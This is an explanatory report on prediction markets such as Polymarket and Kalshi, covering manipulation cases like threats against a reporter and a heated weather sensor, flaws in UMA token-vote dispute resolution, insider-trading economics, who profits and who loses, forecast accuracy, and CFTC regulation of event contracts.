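The day's highest temperature is unusually easy to falsify because it depends on a single reading. Heating a sensor by four degrees for ten minutes can raise the day's maximum by up to four degrees, but a 24-hour average by less than 0.03 degrees. Using several stations would also help guard against tampering. When Bubblemaps compared the airport's readings with those of another Paris sensor, the spike was immediately obvious.

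### Threats against a reporter

On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh, a city west of Jerusalem. Nobody was hurt. Strangers soon began asking him to change the story, as he recounts in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026).

They had bet on a Polymarket contract called "Iran strikes Israel on...?" It paid "yes" if Iran carried out a drone, missile or air strike on Israeli soil that day, but an intercepted missile didn't count, even if its debris caused damage. The outcome therefore depended on whether a warhead or only fragments had landed in the forest. If nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours, "no" would win, according to The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026).

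Traders who bet "no" had some reason to object. The Israeli military's daily report mentioned no missile strikes on March 10, and some traders thought the explosion had come from an intercepted missile. Fabian stood by his report because the blast was so large and the military had told him it was a warhead.

About $200,000 was at stake at the end of March 10, according to the Post's analysis, and traders put in another $7 million while the result was in dispute. Fabian puts the total at more than $14 million. The first emails to him were polite, but then a forged reply circulated in which he appeared to promise a correction. Even if the article never changed, the forgery might have convinced the people who would settle the contract. An acquaintance offered another journalist a share of his winnings if the journalist could persuade Fabian to revise the report.

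A man calling himself Haim sent the death threats on WhatsApp and claimed that Fabian was about to cost him and others $900,000. He described Fabian's neighbourhood and family and counted down the minutes left to change the story. Fabian went to the police and published an account of the threats. Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved and would give their details to the authorities.

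Fabian told the Post that he had considered giving in because the detail "doesn't really matter". Such contracts put reporters in a difficult position. Most readers care little whether a warhead or debris landed in an empty forest, so a small correction would do a reporter almost no harm, but it could earn a bettor hundreds of thousands of dollars. Fabian worried that other journalists might accept the money.

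He didn't change his report, and by mid-March "yes" was trading at 99.75 cents, according to Polyguana's *Will Iran strike Israel on March 10?* (2026). Traders still had an incentive to threaten him. With "no" at a quarter of a cent, $2,500 would have bought a million shares, if that many were for sale, and each would have paid $1 if the market had resolved to "no".

### Words on an earnings call

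Kalshi and Polymarket both offered mention markets, in which people bet on whether someone will say a particular word, for the quarterly earnings call of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, on October 30, 2025. At the end of the call, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following the bets, then read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." His words decided contracts on which people had bet $84,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). Legal Sports Report's *Predictions Integrity Questioned As Coinbase CEO Reads Markets* says people who had bet on those five words on Kalshi instantly won.

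Armstrong did say the words, the transcript was accurate, and the "yes" shares were supposed to pay. He seems to have said them as a joke, but the people who had bought "no" still lost their money. A speaker who secretly held "yes" shares could do the same thing less obviously by working one extra word into an answer.

Kalshi's ban on trading by people who can influence an event covers a speaker's own bets, but it doesn't stop a speaker from saying a word to help a friend or amuse an audience. An exchange could require that the speaker use the word naturally, but someone would then have to judge what counts as natural, and a recording alone would no longer be enough to settle the contract.

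### How Polymarket decides a disputed result

Holders of UMA, a crypto token issued by a separate project of the same name, settle disputes on Polymarket's international exchange. Polymarket's help page *Resolution* describes the procedure.

1. Someone proposes a result and puts up a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to challenge the proposal by putting up the same amount. If nobody does, the contract pays out.
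3. A challenge leads to a second proposal, which anyone can also challenge.
4. After a second challenge, the two sides present their evidence on Discord, a chat service, for 24 to 48 hours.
5. UMA holders vote for about 48 hours. They can choose either result, decide that it is too early to say, or split the payment so that each share is worth 50 cents.

The whole process takes four to six days. Polymarket can publish "additional context" about the rules, which voters should consider, but it says these notes can't change the question's basic intent.

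A challenger who wins gets the $750 back plus $375, half of the other side's bond. One who loses forfeits the $750. For someone with no shares and a chance *q* of winning, a challenge pays on average only if

375*q* > 750(1 − *q*),

so *q* has to exceed two-thirds. But suppose a trader holds 100,000 shares that will be worthless if the proposal stands. Even a 1% chance of reversing it is worth $1,000 to that trader, more than the roughly $740 that the challenge costs on average. The bond therefore discourages frivolous challenges in small markets but does little in large ones.

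An honest correction can also come too late. ISW took about two days to disown its edit, but the window for a first challenge is two hours.

The voting rules can also discourage honest votes. Voters in the minority can lose some of their tokens. This penalty is meant to make people vote for the truth, on the assumption that most others will too. But a voter who believes "yes" is correct and expects the largest holders to choose "no" does better by voting "no".

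### The minerals deal and Zelensky's suit

In March 2025 Polymarket had a contract worth about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. It paid out as "yes", although the two governments didn't sign a deal until April 30. They had settled on a text in February before the signing collapsed, which gave voters a weak but honest reason to choose "yes". But one analysis shared on X found that a single token holder had cast about a quarter of the votes on the outcome, using some five million tokens in three accounts. The holder would still have needed other voters to get that result. Polymarket told users that the result contradicted its own clarification of the rules, but it refused refunds because it did not consider this a market failure.

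The dispute over Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes was much larger, with $237 million in trading. People bet on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit before July 2025, and under the contract's rules the answer depended on a consensus of credible reporting. In June he went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers. Several news outlets called the outfit a suit, others disagreed, and the token holders settled on "no".

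The rules didn't define a suit, so both sides could argue in good faith. Voters who held shares also had a reason to prefer one reading. Large holders own 95% of all UMA tokens, according to blockchain data cited in *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds*. A trader called RememberAmalek, who criticised the system in that article, admitted betting on how UMA holders would vote instead of on the facts.

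Another bettor told DL News that the trick was to have "momentum when it matters" by posting arguments just before the vote, so that opponents would reply too late. The losers were unlikely to get their money back. Polymarket's terms of use say it isn't responsible for the outcomes of disputes.

### Who holds the votes

A 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputed Polymarket markets, according to The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). The newspaper linked at least 60% of active voters to live Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had money in the contract.

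Bloomberg found that nine wallets accounted for about half of all tokens used in three years of votes. These wallets had "essentially always voted together and for the winning position", according to a passage quoted in DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*.

Their winning record doesn't show whether they vote honestly. Nine careful voters would usually agree on easy cases, and most disputes may well be easy. But a bloc with half the votes will almost always win even when it is wrong, particularly if smaller holders copy it to avoid the penalty. Checking their honesty would require comparing the decisions with an independent reading of each contract's rules, especially in disputes where the large voters held shares. The Journal's one-in-five figure shows that conflicts of interest are common, but not how often they changed the result.

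The profit condition from the Bitcoin contracts also applies to voters. In a hypothetical example, a bloc owns $20 million of UMA tokens, and a plainly wrong decision would cut their value by 5%, or $1 million. The bloc would still gain overall if the decision made more than a million of its otherwise worthless shares pay $1 each. A position of that size is plausible in a contract with hundreds of millions of dollars in trading.

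Disputes are also becoming more common. In April 2026 UMA votes settled 230 contracts with more than $1 billion in trading, up from 79 contracts six months earlier, according to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion Dollar Polymarket Disputes*. Polymarket lists far more contracts than it used to, which probably explains part of the rise.

### Disputes with no dishonest act

Many disputes arise without any wrongdoing. In June 2026 traders disagreed about a contract on a "permanent peace deal" between the United States and Iran by June 15. The two countries announced a memorandum of understanding on the day of the deadline. Dina (2026) explains in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that traders argued over whether this interim agreement was "permanent". The $345 million in the title seems to include contracts with other deadlines,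 because ZippFeed's *Polymarket's $120M Iran Deal Contract Heads to UMA Vote* puts the June 15 contract at a little over $120 million. By Wednesday of that week, more than 99% of the voting power had backed "yes".

The vote may have been so lopsided because the answer was obvious, or because minority voters are penalized. People could keep trading while they waited, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem*. By then the price was a forecast of the vote, so it was a poor guide to the chance of peace for newsrooms.

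In another contract, traders bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds a great deal of Bitcoin, would sell any by May 31, 2026. Strategy reported in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31, yet the contract paid out on "no". The filing covered sales up to May 31, so it was almost certainly published after the deadline. The dispute may therefore be about whether the sale had to happen by then or become known by then, which one more sentence in the rules could have made clear.

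Two traders sued Polymarket and its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, in a New York state court on July 3, alleging breach of contract and deceptive practices, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). Their main argument, according to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026), is that the filing was the contract's own settlement source and confirmed the sale. If a court agreed, it would have to decide whether Polymarket can avoid liability by letting token holders decide the outcome.

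Kalshi settles its own contracts and has had wording disputes too. In March 2026 users complained when, after Ali Khamenei's death, it declined to pay out on bets that he would lose power in Iran. Kalshi cited its policy against bets on a person's death. The policy is defensible, but a trader who read only the question could reasonably have expected to win.

### What the platforms have changed

In August 2025, UMA introduced a system that lets only approved addresses propose results for Polymarket's markets, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. According to Polymarket's help page, however, anyone can propose a result. The first list had 37 addresses, including those of employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA, and those of users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95% accuracy.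 The restriction should reduce careless or premature proposals, but it doesn't change who votes, so it would not have prevented the result in the minerals case.

Polymarket and Risk Labs confirmed in 2025 that they planned to improve or replace the voting system. They were working with Eigen Labs, another crypto company, but Bloomberg reported in 2026 that the plans were on hold.

Polymarket could decide disputes itself, as Kalshi does. Nic Carter, a crypto investor, told Finance Magnates that the company should do this instead of "mysterious, anonymous token holders" (*Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, 2026). An exchange that earns fees whichever side wins usually has less reason to favour one result than a voter who holds shares, and traders know whom to sue. But according to the same article, leaving disputes to outsiders has helped Polymarket argue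 that its international exchange is a decentralised system beyond the CFTC's reach. Taking over the decisions would weaken that argument.

Neither system can settle a contract well if the source is false or the question is vague. As of December 6, 2026, UMA voters had another dispute to consider, over a contract on activity in wallets belonging to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unidentified inventor. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reports that traders had challenged two proposals to pay "yes". The rules identify those wallets by labels from Arkham, a private data company, so anyone who could change a label might be able to decide the contract.

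## Who wins, who loses, and whether insiders make prices more accurate

Robin Hanson, the economist who argues that manipulators can improve prices, thinks insiders improve them too and should be free to bet. "You want them trading," he told Fortune (2026) in April, days after US prosecutors unsealed criminal charges over alleged bets on the Maduro raid.

### The case for letting insiders trade

Hanson argues that insiders should be allowed to trade because the purpose of the price is to inform the public. If an aide who has read the mayor's resignation letter buys "yes" shares until the price rises from 30 to 90 cents, anyone who looks at the market knows roughly what the aide knows. If the rules had stopped the aide, the public would still see a 30% chance. Hanson accepts that ordinary bettors may leave a market in which they keep losing to insiders. He said in 2024 that insiders should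 trade "even if that discourages other people from betting", as quoted in *Prediction markets have an inescapable insider trading problem*.

In *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets*, Hanson (2007) grants that limits on insider trading may encourage people to invest in companies, but worries that they also discourage firms from trying new ways to gather information, including prediction markets. He looks for rules that would do less damage to investment or to these experiments. The investment argument is weaker for event contracts, because buying "yes" shares in a resignation doesn't finance a business.

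In 1980, Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made an argument for rewarding informed traders, which Nechepurenko restates. If prices already reflected all information, nobody would pay to find anything out, so people who do research must be able to profit from prices that are somewhat wrong. This is a good reason to reward someone who commissions a poll, but a weaker reason to reward the aide, who got the letter for free and would have known its contents without any market.

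Some legal scholars would therefore separate traders by how they got their information. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* describes a 21-year-old TikToker who flew to San Francisco before the 2026 Super Bowl, timed the national anthem rehearsals from outside the stadium with a stopwatch, and reportedly made more than $50,000 betting on the anthem's length. He breached no one's confidence, and the article argues that the markets exist to reward this kind of work. An article from ECGI, a corporate governance research network, also recommends leaving lawfully informed traders alone and applying existing law to breaches of confidence.

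But accuracy alone can't justify that distinction, because the aide's purchase improves the forecast as much as the TikToker's does. The case against the aide has to rest on the broken duty or on the trade's harm to other people.

### What informed traders cost the others

Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom's 1985 model shows where the insider's profit comes from. Suppose a contract has an even chance of paying $1, and a dealer buys from and sells to anyone who asks. Ten of every 100 traders know the outcome. The other 90 don't, and are equally likely to buy or sell.

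If the event is going to happen, all ten informed traders buy, and so do 45 of the others, making 55 buyers. If it isn't, there are only 45 buyers. The dealer can't tell who is informed, but a purchase is a small piece of evidence that the event will happen. Given a purchase, its probability is

0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45) = 0.55.

A dealer who wants to break even therefore sells at 55 cents and, by the same reasoning, buys at 45. The contract is worth 50 cents to someone who knows nothing, so uninformed traders lose an average of 5 cents a contract whether they buy or sell. An informed trader gains 45 cents. The 90 uninformed traders lose a total of $4.50, which passes through the dealer to the ten informed traders.

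The dealer also learns from the trades and adjusts the price. After one purchase, the dealer thinks the event has a 55% chance and raises the selling price to about 60 cents. When purchases outnumber sales by ten, the estimate reaches 88%, which takes about 100 trades on average if the event is going to happen. Without informed traders, the estimate would stay at 50%.

If half the traders were informed, the estimate would reach 90% after about four trades, but the uninformed traders would lose 25 cents a contract. Many of them would presumably quit, leaving the insiders with hardly anyone to trade with. Hanson is willing to discourage other bettors, but a market can only lose so many of them, because their losses pay insiders for their information.

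Polymarket has no official dealer, so the people who post standing offers fill that role. If they don't suspect that an insider is trading, they sell too cheaply and bear the loss.

### Who makes the money

*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) covers 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits. News reports often describe this group as the top 1% of all users, but it is smaller than that because most users lose money.

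The share of users who lose money is less clear. Three of the researchers write in *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026) that about 40% of users are in profit, while The Edge Singapore, citing the researchers' paper, reports that around 69% lost money, which leaves at most 31% in profit. The two figures may use different measures of profit. The researchers' dataset, *Polymarket Users* (2026), calculates profit in five ways, one of which counts only settled contracts. With either figure, the top 1% of winners would be 0.3% to 0.4% of users. The basic figures also include wash trades, in which one person trades between two of their own wallets and may appear as both a winner and a loser.

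Successful users mostly posted offers and waited for others to accept them, while unsuccessful ones took whatever price was available. The bottom 95% of users also made 56% of their trades at extreme prices, below 10 cents or above 90, compared with 28% for the top 0.1% of earners, according to a passage of the paper quoted in BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*.

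Cheap shares lose money on average. In Qin and Yang's archive, shares below 10 cents cost 5.2 cents on average and lost about 4% of that. The loss seems to be larger on Kalshi. *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, jonbecker's summary of 72.1 million trades, reports that Kalshi contracts priced at 5 cents won only 4.18% of the time, a loss of 16%.

Akey and colleagues examined the most successful accounts and concluded that insider trading probably doesn't explain their profits. This suggests that the typical loser's money goes mostly to fast, professional traders. It doesn't show that insiders are rare, because someone who makes one large bet on a secret may not rank among those accounts. Insiders can also raise the cost of trading indirectly, because people who post offers will widen the gap between their buying and selling prices if they fear selling to one. The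 biggest losers, like the biggest winners, tend to be people who post offers, perhaps because slower ones lose money to faster or better-informed traders.

Many of the professionals use software. Bloomberg found that roughly 5% of Polymarket wallets behaved like bots, and that these produced 75% of the trading volume. They made $131 million in total, most of which went to 823 wallets, and the less active traders lost the same amount. With about two million wallets active since early 2025, that is an average loss of about $70 each.

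Bookmakers often limit or ban customers who keep winning, but Polymarket doesn't, as Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows* points out. This helps professional traders. Michael Boss, a former poker professional who makes 60 trades a minute on Kalshi, told The Wall Street Journal that "the easiest money is going to be in sports", according to Futurism's *Getting Hosed* (2026).

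### Losses and gambling harm

Most people lose little. Almost half of the wallets in Bloomberg's analysis gained or lost less than $10, and about 5%, or 100,000 wallets, lost at least $1,000. Large losses were more common in Pew Research Center's six-week sample, because it drew on people who had just traded in ten busy markets. The typical account in that sample spent a little over $600 and lost less than $2, but 9% lost more than $1,000 and 7% made more than $1,000.

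The heaviest traders did worse. Among the 11% of accounts that made at least 1,000 trades, the typical loss was about $140, and a third lost more than $1,000. These accounts traded on an average of 39 of the 42 days. Trading that often could be a sign of compulsive gambling in a person, but software also trades every day, and the wallet data don't show which accounts are automated.

These figures describe money and don't measure gambling harm, which includes debt, distress, damaged relationships and an inability to stop. A $1,000 loss may be trivial for a trading firm but equal a month's rent for a student. Neither Pew nor Akey and colleagues asked users about their income, debts or health, so their data can't show how many people prediction markets have harmed. Measuring that would require surveys of users or records of their wider finances.

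FlowingData's *More people losing money in prediction markets* (2026) summarises a Washington Post analysis which found that Polymarket users lose money at roughly the same rate as British online bettors did in 2024. That doesn't establish that they suffer addiction or debt at the same rate. The inference is more reasonable for someone betting on football through Kalshi than for someone betting on a cabinet resignation, because the football bettor is doing much the same thing as a bookmaker's customer. In Pew's sample, users who concentrated on sport typically made 69 trades in six weeks, while those who concentrated on politics typically made 13. Gambling harm is therefore probably a better argument about the platforms' main business than about news contracts.

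Advisor Perspectives' *Polymarket's Losers Discovering Age-Old Truth* (2026) calls the figures on concentrated profits "accurate — and meaningless" because other markets look the same. In 2015, 1.3% of daily fantasy sports players took 91% of the profits, and 97% of Brazilian retail futures traders who kept trading for more than 300 days lost money. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Polymarket is unusually bad, but it doesn't show that the losses are harmless, since the same worry applies to fantasy sports and futures.

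### Where the accuracy comes from

Gomez-Cram and colleagues applied the test that randomly reverses each account's bets to 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, covering $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. Three percent of accounts passed, and their trades predicted both later prices and final outcomes. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram writes that the majority produced most of the volume but didn't improve accuracy, and that their losses fund the informed minority.

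According to Nechepurenko, 69% of the gains went to "lucky winners", who made money without passing the skill test, and a little over 30% went to skilled accounts and market makers combined. The lucky group includes three suspicious accounts that had bet on Maduro's removal, because the test can't detect a one-time insider.

There is also some doubt about how long the skill lasts. The 44% of skilled accounts that passed again did so on events held back at random, not on events from a later period. Akey and colleagues found that monthly performance persisted only modestly, and warned that even this might reflect which accounts stayed in the sample.

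Gomez-Cram and colleagues' filter flagged 1,950 new, single-event accounts as suspected insiders. These accounts made an average profit of $15,013, or about $29 million in total. They moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did, according to crypto.news' *Polymarket's smart money is just 3% of users, study finds*, but they bet on too few events to explain the market's overall accuracy.

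Their net buying also predicted final outcomes, but the filter included only accounts that had made at least $1,000, so most of them must have backed the right side. In a fairer test, the researchers checked whether prices became more accurate when these accounts traded more, and found no significant effect. With so few such accounts, the test could easily have missed a real improvement.

Qin and Yang found evidence against Hanson's argument in their archive. They measured how one-sided the trading was in 1,019 markets, on a scale from 0 (balanced buying and selling) to 1 (everyone trading in the same direction). Finance researchers often treat one-sided trading as a sign of informed traders. Markets that scored 0.1 higher had a forecasting error about 0.02 higher, where the error is the squared gap between price and outcome, averaged over the market's life.

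This doesn't show that informed traders made prices worse, because one-sided trading can also come from a frightened crowd. Thinly traded contracts often look one-sided just because they have so few trades. Insiders also have the most to gain where the price is already badly wrong. The measure was available for only three of the eight subject categories, and Qin and Yang call the result indicative. They also found that early large trades, which one might expect to be well informed, backed the right outcome 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.2% for all trades.

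Markets can forecast well without inside information, because traders can study speeches and published data. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) compared Kalshi's prices with standard economic forecasts in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*. Since 2022, the outcome Kalshi's traders considered most likely the day before each Federal Reserve meeting had always matched the actual interest rate decision, a significantly better record than that of interest rate futures. Kalshi's forecasts were also more accurate than the Bloomberg consensus, an average of professional forecasts, on headline inflation, and roughly as accurate on unemployment and on inflation excluding food and energy. About five months before a Fed meeting, they were about as accurate as those of professional forecasters.

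Gomez-Cram reports that Polymarket's prices correctly forecast 78% of company earnings results a day ahead, compared with 62% for analysts. Some of that advantage could come from trading by employees who had seen the figures, but careful research by outsiders could also produce it.

These findings are compatible because they concern different traders and different questions. Professionals who post offers can take most of the profits while a few insiders move prices sharply in a few contracts. Prices can be right on average across thousands of matches and rate decisions but wrong for weeks about a secret raid. In the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's data, longshot bets on military action won about half the time. If prices had already reflected what insiders knew, those shares would have cost more.

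### Accuracy just before the event

Polymarket reported in March 2025 that its prices were 90.4% accurate a month before settlement, counting a contract as correct if its price was on the right side of 50 cents. But 74% of its yes-or-no contracts settle as "no", so a forecaster who always said "no" would be right 74% of the time while missing every contract that settled as "yes".

Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, measured how often prices predicted events before they were reported. They identified 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, such as military strikes, and used an AI system to find the first public report of each. One day before that report, prices had correctly predicted 56% of the events. Prices had correctly predicted all 51 central-bank decisions in a comparison group, whose dates were known in advance.

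Traders find it harder to predict when an event will happen than whether it will. A week before the US strike on Iran of February 28, 2026, a contract on a strike by the end of the year cost 75 cents, while one on a strike by February 28 cost 20. Traders thought a strike was likely, but not that week. Across 282 groups of contracts, each covering one event with different deadlines, only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned timing.

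Fan and colleagues also split each trader's profit into a part for knowing whether an event would happen and a part for knowing when. For *q* shares bought at price *p*, when the contract with the latest deadline costs π,

profit = *q*G(*Y* − π) + *qY*(*y* − G), with G = *p*/π.

Someone who bought 1,000 of the February 28 shares at 20 cents made $800. The market put the chance of a strike by the latest deadline at 75%, so a trader who knew only that a strike would happen by then would have valued each February 28 share at 0.20/0.75, or about 27 cents. That knowledge accounts for $67 of the profit, and knowing when the strike would happen accounts for the other $733. A secret order for an attack is valuable to a bettor mainly because it contains the date.

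The public may get little use from that knowledge if the insider waits until the last hour. Suppose a contract on a military strike trades at 10 cents for 30 days, until an insider's buying raises it to 60 cents an hour before the attack. The squared error of the final price falls from 0.81 to 0.16, but the average squared error over all 720 hours falls only from 0.810 to 0.809. The average better reflects the experience of someone who relied on the price all month.

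Insiders have good reasons to wait or to buy quietly. Plans can change, and a rising price makes the remaining shares more expensive. Van Dyke allegedly began buying a week before the Maduro raid and still paid less than 8 cents a share on average, so anyone watching the price would have learned very little from his trades.

Hanson's supporters could answer that the threat of prosecution is part of the problem. If insiders could trade openly, several people with the same secret might race to buy first, and the price would move days earlier. This argument is plausible for a product launch, where an early leak mostly hurts the company, but an early price move before a raid would also give the target days of warning.

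Prediction market forecasts already have users. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* counts 2,821 contracts that track risks such as wars and bank failures, with $3.8 billion in trading volume, and names energy traders and shipping companies as the clearest beneficiaries during the 2026 Iran war. A 75% chance of a strike by December is more useful to a shipping company than a price that jumps an hour before the strike, when its tanker may already be in the strait.

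Watching the best-informed accounts doesn't seem to solve the timing problem. Fan and colleagues found that a small group of large accounts did profit from betting on dates, but no group's trades helped predict an event within the next few days once the current price was taken into account. Because they read prices once a day, at midnight UTC, their test could easily miss an insider who bought an hour before an attack. Warnings of an event within seven days were more often right when they were based on the contracts for all of a question's deadlines rather than on a single contract. Newsrooms could use this method now without relying on leaks.

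## Which contracts federal law should forbid

In 2003 the US government planned to run a prediction market on the Middle East. DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm, had paid for the design of the "Policy Analysis Market", where traders would have bet on political, economic and military conditions in eight countries. Its designers, who included Robin Hanson, hoped the prices would combine what scattered people knew and give officials earlier warning of trouble than analysts could.

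On July 28, 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan drew attention to a sample screen from the project's website that mentioned the assassination of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, and the overthrow of Jordan's king. The press called the project "terrorism futures", and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before anyone had placed a bet.

Critics objected to letting people profit from killing and feared that a terrorist might bet on his own attack. Defenders replied that the planned stakes were too small to reward an attack, and that a terrorist who did bet would warn the government. Both replies are weaker today, because one trader made about $553,000 on the February 2026 strike on Iran and because anyone can see a warning in a public price. In 2003 critics feared bets by America's enemies, and the prices were meant for American officials. The suspected insiders now include soldiers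 betting on their own side's operations, and the Pentagon worries that hostile intelligence services are reading the prices.

### The special rule

In the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010, Congress created a special rule for event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, conduct that breaks federal or state law, or a similar activity that the CFTC has added by regulation. The agency "may determine" that such a contract is against the public interest, and no registered exchange may then list it, according to *CFTC Proposes a Comprehensive Framework for Prediction Markets* (2026) by Milbank, a law firm that represents Kalshi.

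A contract can therefore involve war or gaming and still be legal. To prohibit it, the CFTC has to find that it harms the public interest, and the word "may" in the statute suggests that the agency can choose whether to review it at all.

In the same law, Congress removed box-office receipts from the legal definition of a commodity, just after the CFTC had approved contracts on how much money films would take. Onions are the only other exclusion, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the agency's June proposal for applying the special rule. Congress could have excluded war or sport in the same way, but it left both to the regulator.

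The CFTC then wrote a regulation that looked stricter than the law. Under Rule 40.11, adopted in 2011, exchanges "shall not list for trading" contracts involving the five named activities. The law firm Cahill says that the rule did not define those activities or specifically require the public-interest analysis that the statute calls for, and that nearly every attempt to apply it has led to a dispute. Read literally, the rule banned every contract on a football match, but it also described a review of individual contracts, which would have been pointless if all of them were already illegal.

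### Two refusals over elections

Nadex was the first exchange to have contracts blocked under the regulation. It was the renamed successor to the prediction market that the CFTC had registered in 2004, and it wanted to list contracts on the 2012 federal elections. The CFTC refused in April 2012, reasoning that the contracts involved gaming because some states treat election bets as gambling.

To decide whether the contracts also harmed the public interest, the agency considered whether businesses would use them to manage risk or set prices. It found that an election's effects on any particular business were too unpredictable for either use. It also worried that people would vote for the candidate they had money on. This objection is weak for ordinary bettors, because one vote hardly ever changes a federal result or the payout, but it is stronger for people who count votes or run campaigns.

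Kalshi faced the same objections in 2023, when the CFTC barred its contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb of the federal district court in Washington ruled in *KalshiEX v. CFTC* that the agency had exceeded its powers. She adopted Kalshi's definition of gaming as playing games, or playing games for stakes, and concluded that the contracts didn't involve gaming because an election isn't a game.

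The CFTC had also argued that the contracts involved unlawful activity, because many states ban betting on elections. Cobb held that the relevant activity was the event behind the contract, and holding an election is legal. The agency's reading would have been far too broad, since buying any event contract is a kind of bet that some state probably forbids. Cobb didn't decide whether election betting harms the public, because the CFTC can consider that only when a contract involves a listed activity.

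Her ruling allowed Kalshi to start selling election contracts about a month before the 2024 vote, after an appeals court refused to suspend it. The CFTC dropped its appeal in 2025. The ruling doesn't bind other courts.

Kalshi's definition became a problem for the company in January 2025, when it started offering contracts on sport, because a football match is a game. A letter to the CFTC's then acting chairman, reprinted in *2026 Membership Book*, argues that under this definition sports contracts "clearly involve gaming". It also cites Senator Blanche Lincoln, who drafted the 2010 amendments. She said during the Senate debate that contracts on events such as the Super Bowl would serve no commercial purpose.

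### The rule of December 4, 2026

In May 2024, before Cobb ruled, the CFTC had proposed to categorically ban contracts on all the listed activities and to define gaming to include bets on elections and awards. Michael Selig, the chairman appointed by President Trump, withdrew that proposal in February 2026. He called it a "frolic into merit regulation" in the agency's announcement (CFTC, 2026), meaning that the agency was judging whether products deserved to exist. But the special rule requires some judgement of that kind, because applying a public-interest test involves deciding what is good for the public.

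Selig's replacement rule, which the CFTC proposed in June and approved on December 4, keeps the test but narrows it. Gayed explains that under the new Rule 40.11, a contract "involves" a listed activity only when something that happens in that activity determines the settlement. A contract on the price of oil after an attack on a refinery doesn't involve war, because the oil price determines who gets paid. A contract on whether the president will say "war" in a speech doesn't involve war either.

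This follows Cobb's reasoning and avoids absurd results, but it leaves out some contracts that worry people. Van Dyke, the soldier accused of betting on the Maduro raid, allegedly put well over 90% of his money on Maduro's removal from power by January 31. A resignation or palace coup would have settled that contract just as well as a raid. An exchange could therefore argue that the contract involved a change of leader and not war, even though US forces removed Maduro.

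The June proposal defined gaming as an activity done for recreation or entertainment, with rules and a measurable outcome that depends on luck, skill or athletic ability. Milbank (2026) points out that this definition excluded elections, Nobel Prizes and Academy Awards. Cleary Gottlieb's *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection with the Special Rule* says the proposal would in effect abandon the agency's 2012 reasoning about elections and accept the result of Kalshi's lawsuit.

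War is harder to define. Congress hasn't formally declared war since 1942, so if the word means only declared wars, the special rule covers almost no conflict in most people's lifetimes. If it means any use of armed force between countries, a contract on a single air strike involves war. The broader reading fits the rule's purpose better, because it would be odd for Congress to worry about bets on assassinations but not about bets on bombing.

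Once a contract involves a listed activity, the CFTC has to weigh the public interest. The June proposal used three factors for every activity:

- how much useful information the price provides
- how far the contract threatens the integrity of the market
- whether the exchange is capable of supervising it

The CFTC would apply the proposed factors "on a contract-by-contract basis", in the words of a comment letter from CME Group (2026). The proposal also had separate factors for each kind of activity. The CFTC rejected Nadex's contracts in 2012 largely because businesses didn't seem to need them to manage risk, whereas the proposal also counted a useful forecast in a contract's favor.

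### How a review works

Under the June proposal, the CFTC would have to make a finding against a contract before banning it, according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC Prediction Markets Rule Defines Gaming*. The head of the division that oversees exchanges could start a review. The statute limits the review to 90 days unless the exchange agrees to an extension.

A news contract can easily open and pay out in that time. Suppose an exchange certifies a contract on February 1 that pays out if the US strikes a named country by the end of the month. Trading can start within days, and the winners are paid by early March. A review that began on the first day of trading could run until May. The 2011 regulation told the agency to ask exchanges to suspend trading during a review, but it didn't require them to agree.

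The number of contracts also makes it hard to review them individually. Traders could choose from more than 8,000 types in May 2026, so reviewing even 1% of them would mean more than 80 cases. The CFTC's history of the special rule lists two refusals in 15 years, one of contracts proposed by Nadex and one of contracts proposed by Kalshi. The agency's general guidance on what it will tolerate probably matters more than its reviews, because an exchange with a valuable licence is unlikely to list something that the CFTC has already described as contrary to the public interest.

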